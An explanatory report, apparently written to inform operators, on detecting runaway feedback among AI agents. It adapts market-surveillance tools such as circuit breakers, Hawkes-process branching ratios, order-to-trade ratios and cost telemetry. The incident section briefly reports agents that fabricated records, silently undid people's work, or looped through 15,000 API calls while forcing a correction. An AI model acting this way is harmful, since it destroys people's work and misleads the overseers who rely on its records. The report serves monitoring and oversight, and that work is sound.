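# Detecting runaway behavior among AI agents where no price gives the alarm

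## What a price tells a market supervisor and what is missing without one

Runaway dynamics occur when each action triggers, on average, at least one more, so that activity sustains or increases itself. Among automated systems, the familiar cases come from financial markets, where trading programs react to prices that other trading programs have just moved. AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or calling services, can create the same kind of feedback outside markets. They react to what other agents do, so one agent's output can keep another busy indefinitely. A market supervisor can watch the price during such a spiral, but someone responsible for agents that write emails or place orders usually has only logs and has to decide which numbers to compute from them.

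In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step toward its task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The outcome one agent observes may be another agent's action. Any channel that allows this counts as a link between them, whether it is a message, a direct request to a service or a file both can edit. When the team consulted companies in mid-2026, deliberately built networks of agents were rare. More often, agents working for different employees came into contact through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' personal agents had begun to use company services. Because these links are not designed, probably nobody plans to log them.

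### Five settings and their records

Outside trading, agents mostly affect each other by messaging, generating content, negotiating, buying things, and calling software services through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program request data or an action from another.

| Setting | What agents do there | What records exist | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | Send and answer email, chat and direct agent-to-agent messages | Sender, recipient, time, thread, text | The mail or chat operator on each side |
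| Content generation | Publish posts, reviews, reports and code | Account, time and text; seldom the item that prompted it | The platform that publishes the text |
| Negotiation | Trade offers on price, dates and terms | The sequence of offers; each side's instructions and limits | Both parties hold the offers, and each alone holds its own instructions |
| Procurement | Place, change and cancel orders | Orders, revisions, confirmations, stock levels | Buyer and supplier, each in its own system |
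| API calls | Request data, computation or actions | Time, credential, size, errors, charge | The service provider and the calling organization |

API calls leave the richest records of the five, but those records aren't organized by the agent's task. A gateway, which is software that sits between a company's agents and an AI provider, logs each request under the credential that came with it, and the invoice adds up charges for a whole account. Microsoft pointed out in a 2026 description of TokenOps, a cost-control system, that a gateway receives isolated requests and cannot link those from the same run, especially when the run uses several credentials or providers.

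Ownership splits the records further. Reid and colleagues observe that an organization fully controls a link between two of its own agents, while contracts or platform terms may govern a link to another company's agent, and a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance. If two companies' purchasing agents enter a loop, each company therefore holds half of the loop's internal record.

### What a price does

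Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that an economy can use knowledge that no single person possesses because the price system is a "mechanism for communicating information". In his example, when someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the price of tin rises and people economize on it without knowing why.

A market supervisor uses the price as a warning. It combines thousands of orders into one public figure that changes with each trade. Supervisors can compare a seven percent fall with one from yesterday or from ten years ago. A fall in price is also a loss to whoever holds the asset, so the price measures some of the harm.

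These properties let exchanges write a trading halt as a short rule. In US stock markets, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close before 3:25 in the afternoon. A fall of 13 percent before that time stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends the trading day. A separate rule for single stocks sets a band around the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, approved this mechanism on May 31, 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*, after piloting simpler single-stock halts from June 2010.

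Neither rule refers to a cause, so the halt works the same way whether the selling comes from bad news or from programs reacting to each other. This makes the halt fast but leaves the diagnosis for later. After four market-wide halts in March 2020, the regulator asked the exchanges that September to study what had happened, and the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) came out at the end of the following March.

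### The argument from the missing price

A simple argument for pessimism about AI agents starts from this contrast.

1. Supervisors catch market crashes because a price moves.
2. Messaging, content generation, negotiation, procurement and API calls have no comparable number.
3. So people will notice runaway behavior in those settings only through the damage it does.

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that only a price-like number could reveal runaway behavior. This is doubtful on its face, since a mail administrator can count messages.

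Still, the conclusion fits much of what companies have reported. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection of incidents from the security vendor Cyera, has 30 cases in which an agent's action took a system offline, including some in which runaway agent loops brought down services. In another 23 cases, the damage was not immediately visible, for instance because an agent had fabricated records or silently undone people's work. The conclusion looks too hopeful for those cases, because even the damage went unnoticed for a while. But the collection is weak evidence about detection, because it includes only incidents that caused harm and that somebody discovered. It cannot show how many loops operators stopped early because of a graph of message counts.

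A market price can stay steady while agents build up positions that could later cause a crash. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots), warns that agents with similar training data may generate correlated trading signals and take the same positions. If they then unwound those positions rapidly, they could cause a flash crash, a collapse and recovery within minutes like that of May 2010. The survey calls this risk mechanistically plausible, which is a weaker claim than saying it has been observed.

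*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market for a single asset with LLM traders, a market maker and "noise traders", and measured the average gap between the price and the asset's fair value. The gap shrank steadily as LLM traders replaced noise traders, for all three model families tested. To a supervisor watching only the price, the market would have seemed to get healthier as more of its participants came to behave alike. That impression may have been correct, since the paper concludes that correlated behavior among the models need not destabilize a market. The result supports the narrow point that a well-behaved price carries little information about how independent the traders are.

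Prices also move sharply in response to real economic news. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, attributes the volatility behind the March 2020 halts to the COVID-19 pandemic. Whether trading halts also depends on where the threshold is set. IEX, a US stock exchange, describes an earlier episode in which the market-wide circuit breaker did not trip and the consensus afterward was that it should have, so the exchanges narrowed the thresholds. Price-based detection in markets therefore misses some events and raises some debatable alarms, which lowers the standard that a substitute has to meet.

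### Indicator, baseline and telemetry

A small example makes it easier to judge whether substitutes exist in the other settings. Suppose two purchasing agents at a hospital share responsibility for one order of gloves. The discount agent must reach the quantity discount, which starts at 120 boxes, and the storeroom agent must keep deliveries at or below 100. The discount agent raises the order to 120, the storeroom agent cuts it to 100, and they continue like this with one revision every 30 seconds. Each revision triggers exactly one more (a branching ratio of one), so the activity sustains itself without growing. Every change is valid and comes from an agent with the authority to make it. The value of the order stays within a narrow range, no gloves ship, and nobody suffers a loss until the shelf is empty.

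Telemetry is the measurements and logs that a running system reports about itself. Here it is the purchasing software's log, which has a line for each revision with the order number, the time, the agent, and the old and new quantities. An indicator is a quantity computed from records of activity and watched for signs of trouble, such as revisions per order per hour, here 120. The baseline is the level and pattern of activity expected when nothing is wrong. If glove orders normally go through three revisions in two days, 120 an hour is clearly abnormal, but a supervisor without that history couldn't tell.

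The word "pattern" in the definition of a baseline matters because the number of revisions alone can mislead. If the same two agents revised the order only once every eight hours, they would make six revisions in two days, which could pass for ordinary fine-tuning. They would still alternate between 100 and 120, so the share of revisions that restore an earlier value might be a better indicator. A high count can also be a false alarm. During a real shortage, a supplier might change its delivery forecast every hour, and agents that revised the order 40 times in response would be acting correctly.

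Trading produces prices whether or not a supervisor wants them, but the revision count, however good an indicator it is, exists only if somebody chose to log revisions and add them up. Nobody outside the hospital can see it.

Some designers of agent systems have already proposed halts triggered by numbers like these. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for circuit breakers in economies of agents. Triggers include rapid increases in how often agents transact, one group of agents monopolizing resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The response would begin locally, with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular fast-moving agents, and could extend to a pause on all non-essential activity. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes fixed ceilings, by default 40 tool calls per agent per task and 120 messages per unit of work. The message ceiling is intended expressly to prevent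 loops. If each glove revision counted as a message, the two hospital agents would reach it after an hour. A fixed ceiling needs no baseline, so it can be used in a new system with no history, but it doesn't distinguish a loop from a hard but productive task that needs more than 120 messages.

No single number in these proposals has all the properties of a price, but several together might have many of them. Message volume is continuous and easy to count, though it has no fixed relation to harm. Delay, the time that requests spend waiting, rises when activity exceeds what a system can handle. Variety, meaning how much agents' choices differ from one another, can help reveal the correlation that a stable price can hide. Cost, like a price, is measured in money.

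### Computing cost as a substitute price

Of the candidate signals, cost most resembles a price. AI providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, so the cost of a run is the number of tokens in and out of each call, multiplied by their prices and added up over all the calls. Microsoft treats the number of calls as the number of sequential steps in a run multiplied by the number of sub-agents working in parallel. Cost therefore rises when an agent keeps repeating a loop or spawning sub-agents.

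A runaway agent can run up a large bill before anyone notices. Google's security firm Mandiant documented one such case, which Pogorelec (2026) reported in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* and Churchill (2026) retold in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial-services company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, the formatting tool it called failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. It made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour and disrupted live business transactions before anyone caught it. The $50,000 bill works out to roughly $3 a call and more than $800 a minute.

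Ordinary billing tools are very slow compared with that rate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates its budget figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that their spending may pass their threshold before it notifies them. AWS says the underlying billing data refreshes at least once a day. The whole ledger episode would fit between two budget updates with hours to spare, and a loop continuing at the same rate for eight hours would cost about $400,000.

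Token counts are the useful signal for an alarm because they arrive much sooner than dollar amounts, which are better for accounting. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* reports an organization's token use in one-minute intervals, typically within five minutes, but reports costs only by the day. Datadog, a monitoring company that collects the same data for customers, gives delays of about 10 minutes for usage and 24 to 48 hours for cost. Five minutes of the ledger loop would have cost about $4,000, a tolerable loss before an alarm.

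A faster bill would still be ambiguous, because a large charge can come from theft or from deliberate spending. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that thieves using stolen credentials have run up more than $100,000 in a single day on victims' accounts. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, describes enthusiasts who intentionally run up monthly token bills above $150,000. Smaller waste may not stand out at all. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes a software executive whose agent wasted that amount over one weekend, at perhaps $20 an hour, which would be too little to notice in the budget of any large company. The glove agents would add even less, about $29 a day at an assumed cent per revision.

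Microsoft deals with the delay by keeping a running total of spending for each task and checking it before every call. In an early version, two agents shared a task with a $2 limit, but each counted its own spending from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every local check passed. Moving the count to one shared ledger fixed this. In 27 test trials, the controls cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents compared with no controls, and the share of runs that finished within their limit rose from 67 to 96 percent. Microsoft was testing its own product on a small number of very cheap runs, and "no controls" is an easy comparison to beat. Still, the results suggest that a live count can stop a loop that a monthly cap would miss. Microsoft concedes that the count cannot show whether the money bought a correct answer.

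Some activity never shows up as cost. On Anthropic's enterprise plans, the cost reports leave out usage covered by a fixed per-user fee, so an agent looping under such a plan adds nothing to the figure. Cost figures also show only what the agent's operator is charged, and in messaging and content generation much of the burden falls on the people who have to read what the agent sends.

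## When activity feeds itself: the branching ratio

Bills and message counts measure how much agents do. To identify runaway dynamics, a supervisor also has to know what caused the activity, because it is runaway when each action triggers, on average, at least one more. Activity is exogenous if something outside the system caused it, and endogenous if earlier activity within the system did. A customer's email to a company's agent is exogenous. If the agent then asks a colleague's agent for a delivery date, the question and the answer are both endogenous.

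Much harmless activity looks alarming on a graph of traffic. A payroll agent that sends 10,000 payslips at the end of the month produces a large spike, but nobody replies and the agent stops at the end of its list. When an airline cancels a flight, 300 travelers' agents may contact the rebooking service in the same minute because they all received the same news, but no request causes another. A request for sales figures may set off five questions, then two clarifications, then a single answer. This is a real cascade, but it goes one way and dies out. The only runaway among these four cases is the glove agents described earlier, which keep reversing each other's changes to an order, and they produce less traffic than the payroll agent or the travelers' agents.

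The distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the two glove agents belonged to different companies, each company would count the other's revisions as exogenous.

### The arithmetic of n

The branching ratio, written n, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Suppose that n is 0.9 and one outside message arrives. It triggers 0.9 messages on average, those trigger 0.81, and so on. The total, including the first message, is

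$$1 + n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

which is 10 when n = 0.9 and 100 when n = 0.99. All but one of those events are endogenous, so the endogenous share of activity is n itself. If n is 0.9, then 90 percent of the traffic is a response to other traffic.

The sum is infinite once n reaches 1. At n = 1.1, each generation is 10 percent larger than the one before, so a single first event leads to about 117 events in the fiftieth generation after it.

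These are averages, and individual chains vary. If the number of replies to each message follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, about 82 percent of chains that start from one message die out even at n = 1.1. So a supervisor who has seen several chains die out can't conclude that n is below 1. At exactly n = 1, every such random chain eventually ends, though it may take arbitrarily long, whereas the glove loop never ends because it involves no chance.

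Looking only at large incidents creates the opposite error. Any finished cascade of 100 events contains one initial event and 99 triggered ones, so it averages 0.99 triggered events per event, whatever the system's usual n. Filimonov and Sornette (2012) point out in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* that earlier studies of book sales and YouTube views had this bias because they selected blockbusters. A fair estimate has to include all the messages that got no reply.

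### Why growth stops

At n = 1.1, a single event would lead to about 190 million events in the two-hundredth generation. If each generation took 30 seconds, reaching that point would take 100 minutes. Real systems run out of something long before then, such as money, computing capacity or recipients who haven't yet received the message.

The shortage ends the growth by lowering n. If a provider accepts only 1,000 calls a minute and agents try to make 1,100, each successful call leads on average to fewer further successful calls, and n for successful calls falls to about 1. Activity then stays at the ceiling because each call still produces about one replacement. A flat line on a graph can therefore mean that a runaway has filled the available capacity. An exhausted budget instead lowers n to zero, and the activity stops.

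### The Hawkes process

Counting triggered events is easy if the log records what prompted each one. Otherwise, an analyst has to infer n from timing. The usual model is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes described in 1971 and seismologists use for aftershocks. In it, each event temporarily raises the rate of later events:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu(t) + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i)$$

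Here λ(t) is the intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time at moment t, given everything that has happened so far. The background rate μ(t) is the rate of exogenous events. The sum runs over past events, which occurred at times t_i, and the kernel φ gives the amount that each one adds to the rate after a given delay. The area under φ is the number of events that one event directly triggers, so it equals n.

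A common choice is the exponential kernel, φ(u) = nβe^(−βu), where u is the time since the event and β sets how fast the influence fades. Suppose people send a group of agents two requests an hour, n is 0.5, and β is 6 per hour, which gives a time constant of ten minutes. Each message immediately adds 3 per hour to the rate, and ten minutes later about 1.1 of that remains. The long-run average rate is μ/(1 − n), or 4 messages an hour. If n rose to 0.9 while people sent requests at the same rate, the average would rise to 20.

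### Estimating n from timestamps alone

The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the values of μ, n and β that make the observed timestamps most probable. Each set of values gets a score, which is the sum of the logarithm of λ at every event time minus the total number of events the model predicts for the whole period. The score is therefore best when λ is high at the times events occur and low during quiet stretches. If messages come in bursts, a model with some self-excitation will usually score best. The method uses only timestamps, not the messages' text, senders or recipients.

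Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, derived a shortcut that needs only the counts of events in equal windows of time:

$$n \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}$$

Independent events at a constant rate have a variance equal to their mean, which gives n = 0. Clustering raises the variance. Suppose a mail server records 12, 15, 9, 64, 41, 13, 11 and 35 agent messages in eight successive hours. The mean is 25 and the variance is about 392, so the estimate of n is 0.75. Eight windows are far too few for a reliable figure, and windows that are short compared with how long a message's effects last make the estimate too low.

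The formula would still give 0.75 if the agents never answered each other and the fourth, fifth and eighth hours were busy because customers wrote in after a product announcement. The true n would then be 0, and more data would not fix the error.

### The dispute over market data

Financial researchers have argued about this problem since 2012, using very large datasets. Filimonov and Sornette studied the E-mini S&P 500 future, a heavily traded contract on the US stock index, from 1998 to 2010. They counted each change in its mid-price, the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers, as an event, which gave them 24 million events. They fitted an exponential kernel in windows of 10 to 30 minutes and found that n rose from about 0.3 before mid-2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the rise to algorithmic trading.

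They also compared two sharp falls in 2010 with similar price drops and volumes. On April 27, after a downgrade of Greek debt, n stayed in its normal range. In the flash crash of May 6, it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. It was already abnormal at 2:30 p.m., 15 minutes before the peak, when the trading rate was still growing much as it had in April. Such an early warning would be useful to a supervisor, but two events chosen afterward cannot establish how often the indicator would give false alarms.

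Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, examined the same contract and found n close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. They used a kernel that fades much more slowly and fitted it to two months of data at a time. To explain the disagreement, they generated artificial data with n fixed at 1 and reactions that sped up over the years. Analyzing these data in 30-minute windows with an exponential kernel gave values below 1 that rose steadily, much like the published ones. On this account, short windows capture only fast reactions, so the published estimates rose as reactions sped up, even though n stayed close to 1.

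Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied with their own simulations in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They created data with a known n, added imperfections found in real records, and then estimated n from the altered data.

| Simulated data | True n | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the gaps between events replaced by gaps twice as long as the longest | 0.7 | 0.98 |
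| Two stretches joined, with background rates 40% apart | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two stretches joined, with different branching ratios | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Independent events, with daily rates copied from the real market | 0 | About 1 |
| Independent events, bundled by the second but treated as accurate to the millisecond | 0 | 0.86 |

The long gaps caused this bias only with slowly fading kernels, not with the exponential kernel. Changes in the background rate inflated n with any kernel, because a busier stretch resembles a burst of self-excitation. The usual tests of fit did not detect the error in the simulation with independent events and changing daily rates.

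Hardiman and Bouchaud answered in 2014 with their shortcut formula. With windows fixed at 30 seconds, they reproduced the rise in n. When they halved the window every 18 months to keep pace with faster trading, the rise disappeared. With longer windows, n approached 1. They conceded that markets have n = 1 only if the Hawkes process describes them exactly.

Later studies let the background rate vary. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (Omi, Hirata and Aihara, 2017) analyzed 122 trading days of a future on Japan's Nikkei index. The average n was 0.81 with a constant background and 0.41 with a flexible one. On April 28, 2016, the Bank of Japan disappointed traders by leaving its policy unchanged. The same timestamps from that day's session gave an n of 0.91 with a background that could bend only every two hours, 0.87 with one that could bend every half hour, and 0.48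 with the flexible one.

Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, also used a flexible background and strongly rejected n = 1 for the markets they studied. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that assuming a constant background biases the estimate little over periods of up to two hours, but can raise it by as much as 0.3 over several days. With similar methods, Wehrli and Sornette (2022), in *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks*, found daily values of n of about 0.8 for the E-mini future and 0.6 for the euro-dollar exchange rate. Their estimates still rose close to 1 in the 2010 flash crash and the October 2016 crash of the pound.

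The evidence favors values of n clearly below 1 on ordinary days. Sornette co-wrote three of the four later studies, but Omi's separate group reached a similar conclusion. But a flexible background that follows total activity too closely absorbs real feedback and pushes the estimate of n toward zero, as Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge. The estimate depends on whether slow changes in activity come from outside the system or from slow reactions within it, and timestamps alone may not show which. An alarm set at, say, n = 0.9 would therefore mean little unless everyone used the same model. Comparing a system with its own past, using the same method throughout, is more defensible.

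### A stable system near the edge

Suppose each message in a company goes to five agents, and each of them replies with probability 0.19. Then n = 5 × 0.19 = 0.95. One outside message leads to 20 messages in total, on average, before the system goes quiet, so by definition this isn't runaway.

Suppose someone edits the agents' instructions to make them slightly more courteous, and the probability of a reply rises to 0.21. That brings n to 1.05. Adding a sixth agent to the mailing list instead, with no change in anyone's behavior, would bring n to 1.14. Any increase of more than about 5.3 percent in replies per message would push n above 1, and no individual agent would seem to be malfunctioning.

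A system with n = 0.95 is stable, but the distance 1 − n is more informative. As that distance shrinks, the same outside message produces more traffic: 20 messages at n = 0.95, 40 at 0.975 and 100 at 0.99. Wehrli and Sornette note that the time a system needs to settle after a shock grows in the same proportion. An operator could therefore track how long agents take to go quiet after a routine input, without estimating n. This would help if n rose gradually over weeks, but much less with an edited instruction, which can raise n from 0.95 to 1.05 in one step.

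An operator can also send a harmless test message and count what follows, an experiment that a market supervisor can hardly run. But when n is close to 1, the results vary widely by chance. If the number of replies to each message follows a Poisson distribution with n = 0.95, the total averages 20 messages with a standard deviation of about 87, so it would take about 300 tests to reduce the standard error of the average to 5 messages.

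### Using n on agent traffic

Agents differ far more than price changes do, so a single average can mislead badly. Suppose one announcement prompts 500 agents to file a ticket each, and no ticket prompts anything further. The log contains 501 events, 500 of them triggered by the announcement, so each event triggers 0.998 others on average, even though there is no feedback. If a log instead records the glove agents' 120 revisions each hour alongside 12,000 unrelated messages that trigger nothing, the average is about 0.01, even though the loop runs forever.

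The remedy is to estimate a separate number for each pair of agents, or kinds of event, and arrange the numbers in a matrix. The matrix's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is the factor by which activity grows or shrinks per generation in the long run. It is 0 for the tickets and 1 for the glove agents. *HawkesLLM* (2026) uses this kind of Hawkes model to simulate agents that produce text, and checks stability with the spectral radius. The shortcut formula doesn't help here because it has no simple extension to several interacting streams, according to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015).

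Methods built to detect bursts can also miss a steady loop like the glove loop. With exactly 120 revisions every hour, the variance is zero and the shortcut formula fails. An exponential kernel would probably work no better, because it makes the next event most likely immediately after the last one, and a fit would tend to treat the steady revisions as background.

Better logs would avoid most of these difficulties. If every message or call carried the identifier of the item that prompted it, an operator could calculate n by counting, after allowing time for late replies. Email threads already come close to this. The log would also need to include outside inputs such as scheduled jobs, because an agent that wakes every hour may answer ten messages at once and create a burst not caused by feedback. Where identifiers are missing, the timestamps have to be accurate and the background model has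 to work in real time. Omi and colleagues warn that their model does not, because its estimate for each moment uses later data as well as earlier data.

Partial records make the inference harder still. *Central limit theorem for a partially observed interacting system of Hawkes processes* (2026) models individuals who send each other messages and estimates how densely they are connected when an observer sees only some of them. The result covers only systems with n below 1, so it doesn't apply once a runaway has begun.

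In 2026, researchers who applied Hawkes processes to AI agents mostly used them to generate activity. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) found that LLM agents simulating an email network were too responsive, and that prompting them all at the same intervals may inflate total traffic. It proposes using a Hawkes process to set when each agent becomes active. Its findings are indirect evidence that agents without this control may have a higher n than the people they imitate. No one seems to have published a careful estimate of n for live traffic between companies' agents.

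Data from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, allow a crude estimate of the branching ratio, n. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents. If every post were exogenous and every comment a response to an earlier item, n would be the comments' share of the total, or 0.82. The true ratio could be higher, because posts can prompt other posts. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on the site for a month, found that they posted more after their posts received many upvotes. It also found that early hostility in a thread increased conflict in later replies, but that agents usually disengaged instead of escalating, which would keep n lower.

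The figure could also be too high. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, found shallow conversations and many duplicated messages. Its author could not verify that autonomous agents had written everything. A comment that a person told an agent to write has an outside cause, even though the log records it as a reply.

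## What market surveillance watches besides price

US futures regulators have better records than researchers had for Moltbook because they receive the account numbers on both sides of every trade. Those records show who traded with whom during the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which prices alone don't show.

### The flash crash

The crash began in the E-mini S&P 500 future, the contract that researchers later used to estimate the branching ratio. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with traders already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. By 2:45, it had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen rapidly. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading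 for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Some individual stocks kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 percent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. By 3:08, most prices had returned to normal.

This account comes from the joint report that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published about five months later. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. According to the report, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold a position for long, traded more than 27,000 contracts in the last 14 seconds before the pause. That was about half of all volume, but they bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold.

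### Gross and net activity

A group's gross activity is its purchases plus its sales, and its net activity is its purchases minus its sales. In those 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings.

Suppose firm A sells a contract to firm B, B sells it to C, and C sells it back to A. The log records three trades, but each firm holds what it held before, and nobody outside the circle has bought anything. The fund needed buyers who would keep its contracts. It sold an average of roughly 600 every 14 seconds, and the high-frequency traders' net buying was about a third of that.

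The selling program made things worse because it set its pace by gross volume. Every 10,000 contracts that changed hands allowed it to sell another 900, even if traders were passing the same few contracts around. This feedback is weak by itself, since each contract traded prompts the program to sell only 0.09 more. It becomes self-sustaining if each contract the program sells leads to about eleven contracts of trading in total.

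Some participants normally trade far more in gross terms than in net terms. Intermediaries buy from one trader and sell to another soon afterward, and Kirilenko and colleagues identified them partly by how they kept returning to a small position. Over the four days studied, the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far below the 75,000 that the fund wanted to sell. A supervisor therefore has to compare a group's ratio of gross to net trading with that group's usual ratio over windows of the same length.

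Watching each firm for unusual behavior would probably not have helped. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same second-by-second relationship to price changes during the crash as on the three days before. That relationship changed only among the intermediaries who traded less, called Market Makers in the paper. So the high-frequency traders, who did half the trading in the final seconds, may have been working as designed.

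Some disputed the regulators' account of what caused the crash. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported doubts in the industry and suggested that the back-and-forth trading might be a misleading clue. Nanex, a data vendor, argued that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately, though later researchers found that about half of its orders were of that type. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison of 27,000 with 200, which only requires adding up trades by account.

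The closest counterpart among AI agents is the number of handoffs per finished task. Suppose a group of support agents makes 600 handoffs an hour and closes 200 tickets, or three handoffs per ticket. If the same 600 handoffs close only four tickets, the ratio rises to 150, but a graph of message volume would look unchanged. In the glove example, the two agents add or remove 20 boxes 120 times an hour, which makes 2,400 boxes of gross change and no net change.

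Most agents' work can't cancel out exactly the way box counts and futures contracts can. A draft that returns to its first author after five handoffs may be much better or almost unchanged. Whether a task is finished is also a matter of judgment, since an agent can close a ticket without solving the problem. In the market, progress meant that somebody outside the circle held the contract. An operator could apply a similar test by counting a task as finished only when the customer, or another party outside the group of agents, accepts the result.

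### Messages, cancellations and the order-to-trade ratio

The message rate is the number of messages that traders send to a trading venue in a given period, including orders that never lead to a trade. At a December 2010 hearing, published as the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Efficiency, Stability, and Integrity of the U.S. Capital Markets* (2011), Senator Carl Levin displayed a stack of paper nearly five inches high, listing more than 29,000 orders, changes, cancellations and executions for a single stock in a single second. The stack shows how much data there is, but judging whether that second was unusual requires an ordinary second for comparison.

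Cancellations are also ambiguous. In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler* (2010), from the same hearing, the CFTC's chairman defined spoofing, which US law prohibits, as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. He also described "sniping", in which a program submits and quickly cancels orders to look for hidden buyers and sellers. An intermediary may cancel just as often because price changes have made its old offers out of date. The log records the same entry in each case and does not show the trader's intent.

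European law combines orders and completed trades in a ratio. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), a venue has to calculate two figures for each member and each financial instrument, at least at the end of every trading session:

$$\text{ratio by number} = \frac{\text{number of orders}}{\text{number of transactions}} - 1$$

$$\text{ratio by volume} = \frac{\text{volume of orders}}{\text{volume of transactions}} - 1$$

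An "order" here means any submission, modification or cancellation. A modification to an ordinary limit order counts as two orders, because it amounts to a cancellation and a new order. If a trader places one such order, modifies it ten times and then completes the trade, the count is 21 orders for one transaction, and the ratio by number is 20.

The two ratios catch different behavior. Suppose a trader offers 1,000 shares, cancels the offer, and then trades 10 shares through a second order. The ratio by number is only 2, but the ratio by volume is 200 if the cancellation also counts as 1,000 shares, as the definition of an order implies. A member breaches the limit by exceeding the maximum on either ratio. The regulation prescribes how to calculate the ratios, and each venue chooses its own maximum.

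Some cancellations don't count toward the limit, including those that follow a lost connection or the use of a kill function, which withdraws a trader's orders in an emergency. Otherwise, a trader could breach the limit by shutting down a faulty program. An agent operator would need the same exception for cleanup messages sent after an emergency stop.

A throttle slows activity above a set rate without stopping it. The EU's main directive on financial markets requires venues to be able to slow the flow of orders when their systems might reach capacity, and a companion regulation from 2016 requires them to limit each member's orders per second. These organizational rules are under revision, and in April 2025 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, sent the Commission a draft that adds provisions on circuit breakers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume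 cap and transparency calculations* (2025). The UK keeps its own version of the ratio rule, the FCA's *MiFID RTS 9*.

The glove agents are slow enough to stay under almost any throttle. The ratio suits them better, but it can't be calculated when no gloves ship. The European method counts their 120 modifications an hour as 240 orders, which would then be divided by zero transactions. An operator who adapts the formula has to handle this case, perhaps by counting the revisions since the last completed order, or the worst loops will appear in the report as missing data.

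### Depth, delay and self-trading

The depth of an order book is the quantity that traders stand ready to buy or sell near the market price. By 2:45:28 on the day of the crash, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini, less than 1 percent of the depth that morning. Depth measures how vulnerable the market is to the next order, because even a modest sale can move the price a long way when depth is thin.

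The CME's safeguard used this information. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Executing one can push the price down to the level of the next, which then executes too. If the book held too few opposing orders to keep such a chain from moving the E-mini beyond a range of 6 index points, the safeguard paused trading. It could therefore act before the whole fall happened. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place.

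Data-feed delay is the time between an event at a venue and its appearance on traders' screens. On May 6, quotes from the New York Stock Exchange reached the public feed late for many stocks, and some firms stopped trading because their data sources disagreed. The joint report did not treat these delays as a primary cause of the crash, but it concluded that uncertainty about data can change how participants act. Late data can also affect an AI agent's actions, as when an agent reads an old inventory figure and orders goods that have already arrived.

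Self-trading occurs when one owner is on both sides of a trade. The owner may be trying to make a market look busy, or two of its programs may have traded with each other by accident. A supervisor needs to know who owns each account to detect it. Gensler told the Senate that the CFTC's daily data listed account numbers but not owners or controllers, so staff had been identifying the more active traders by hand. Without that information, two accounts belonging to one firm could look like unrelated traders. Agents that share a credential create the opposite error, because a conversation between two of them can look like one agent's activity.

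### VPIN and whether it adds anything

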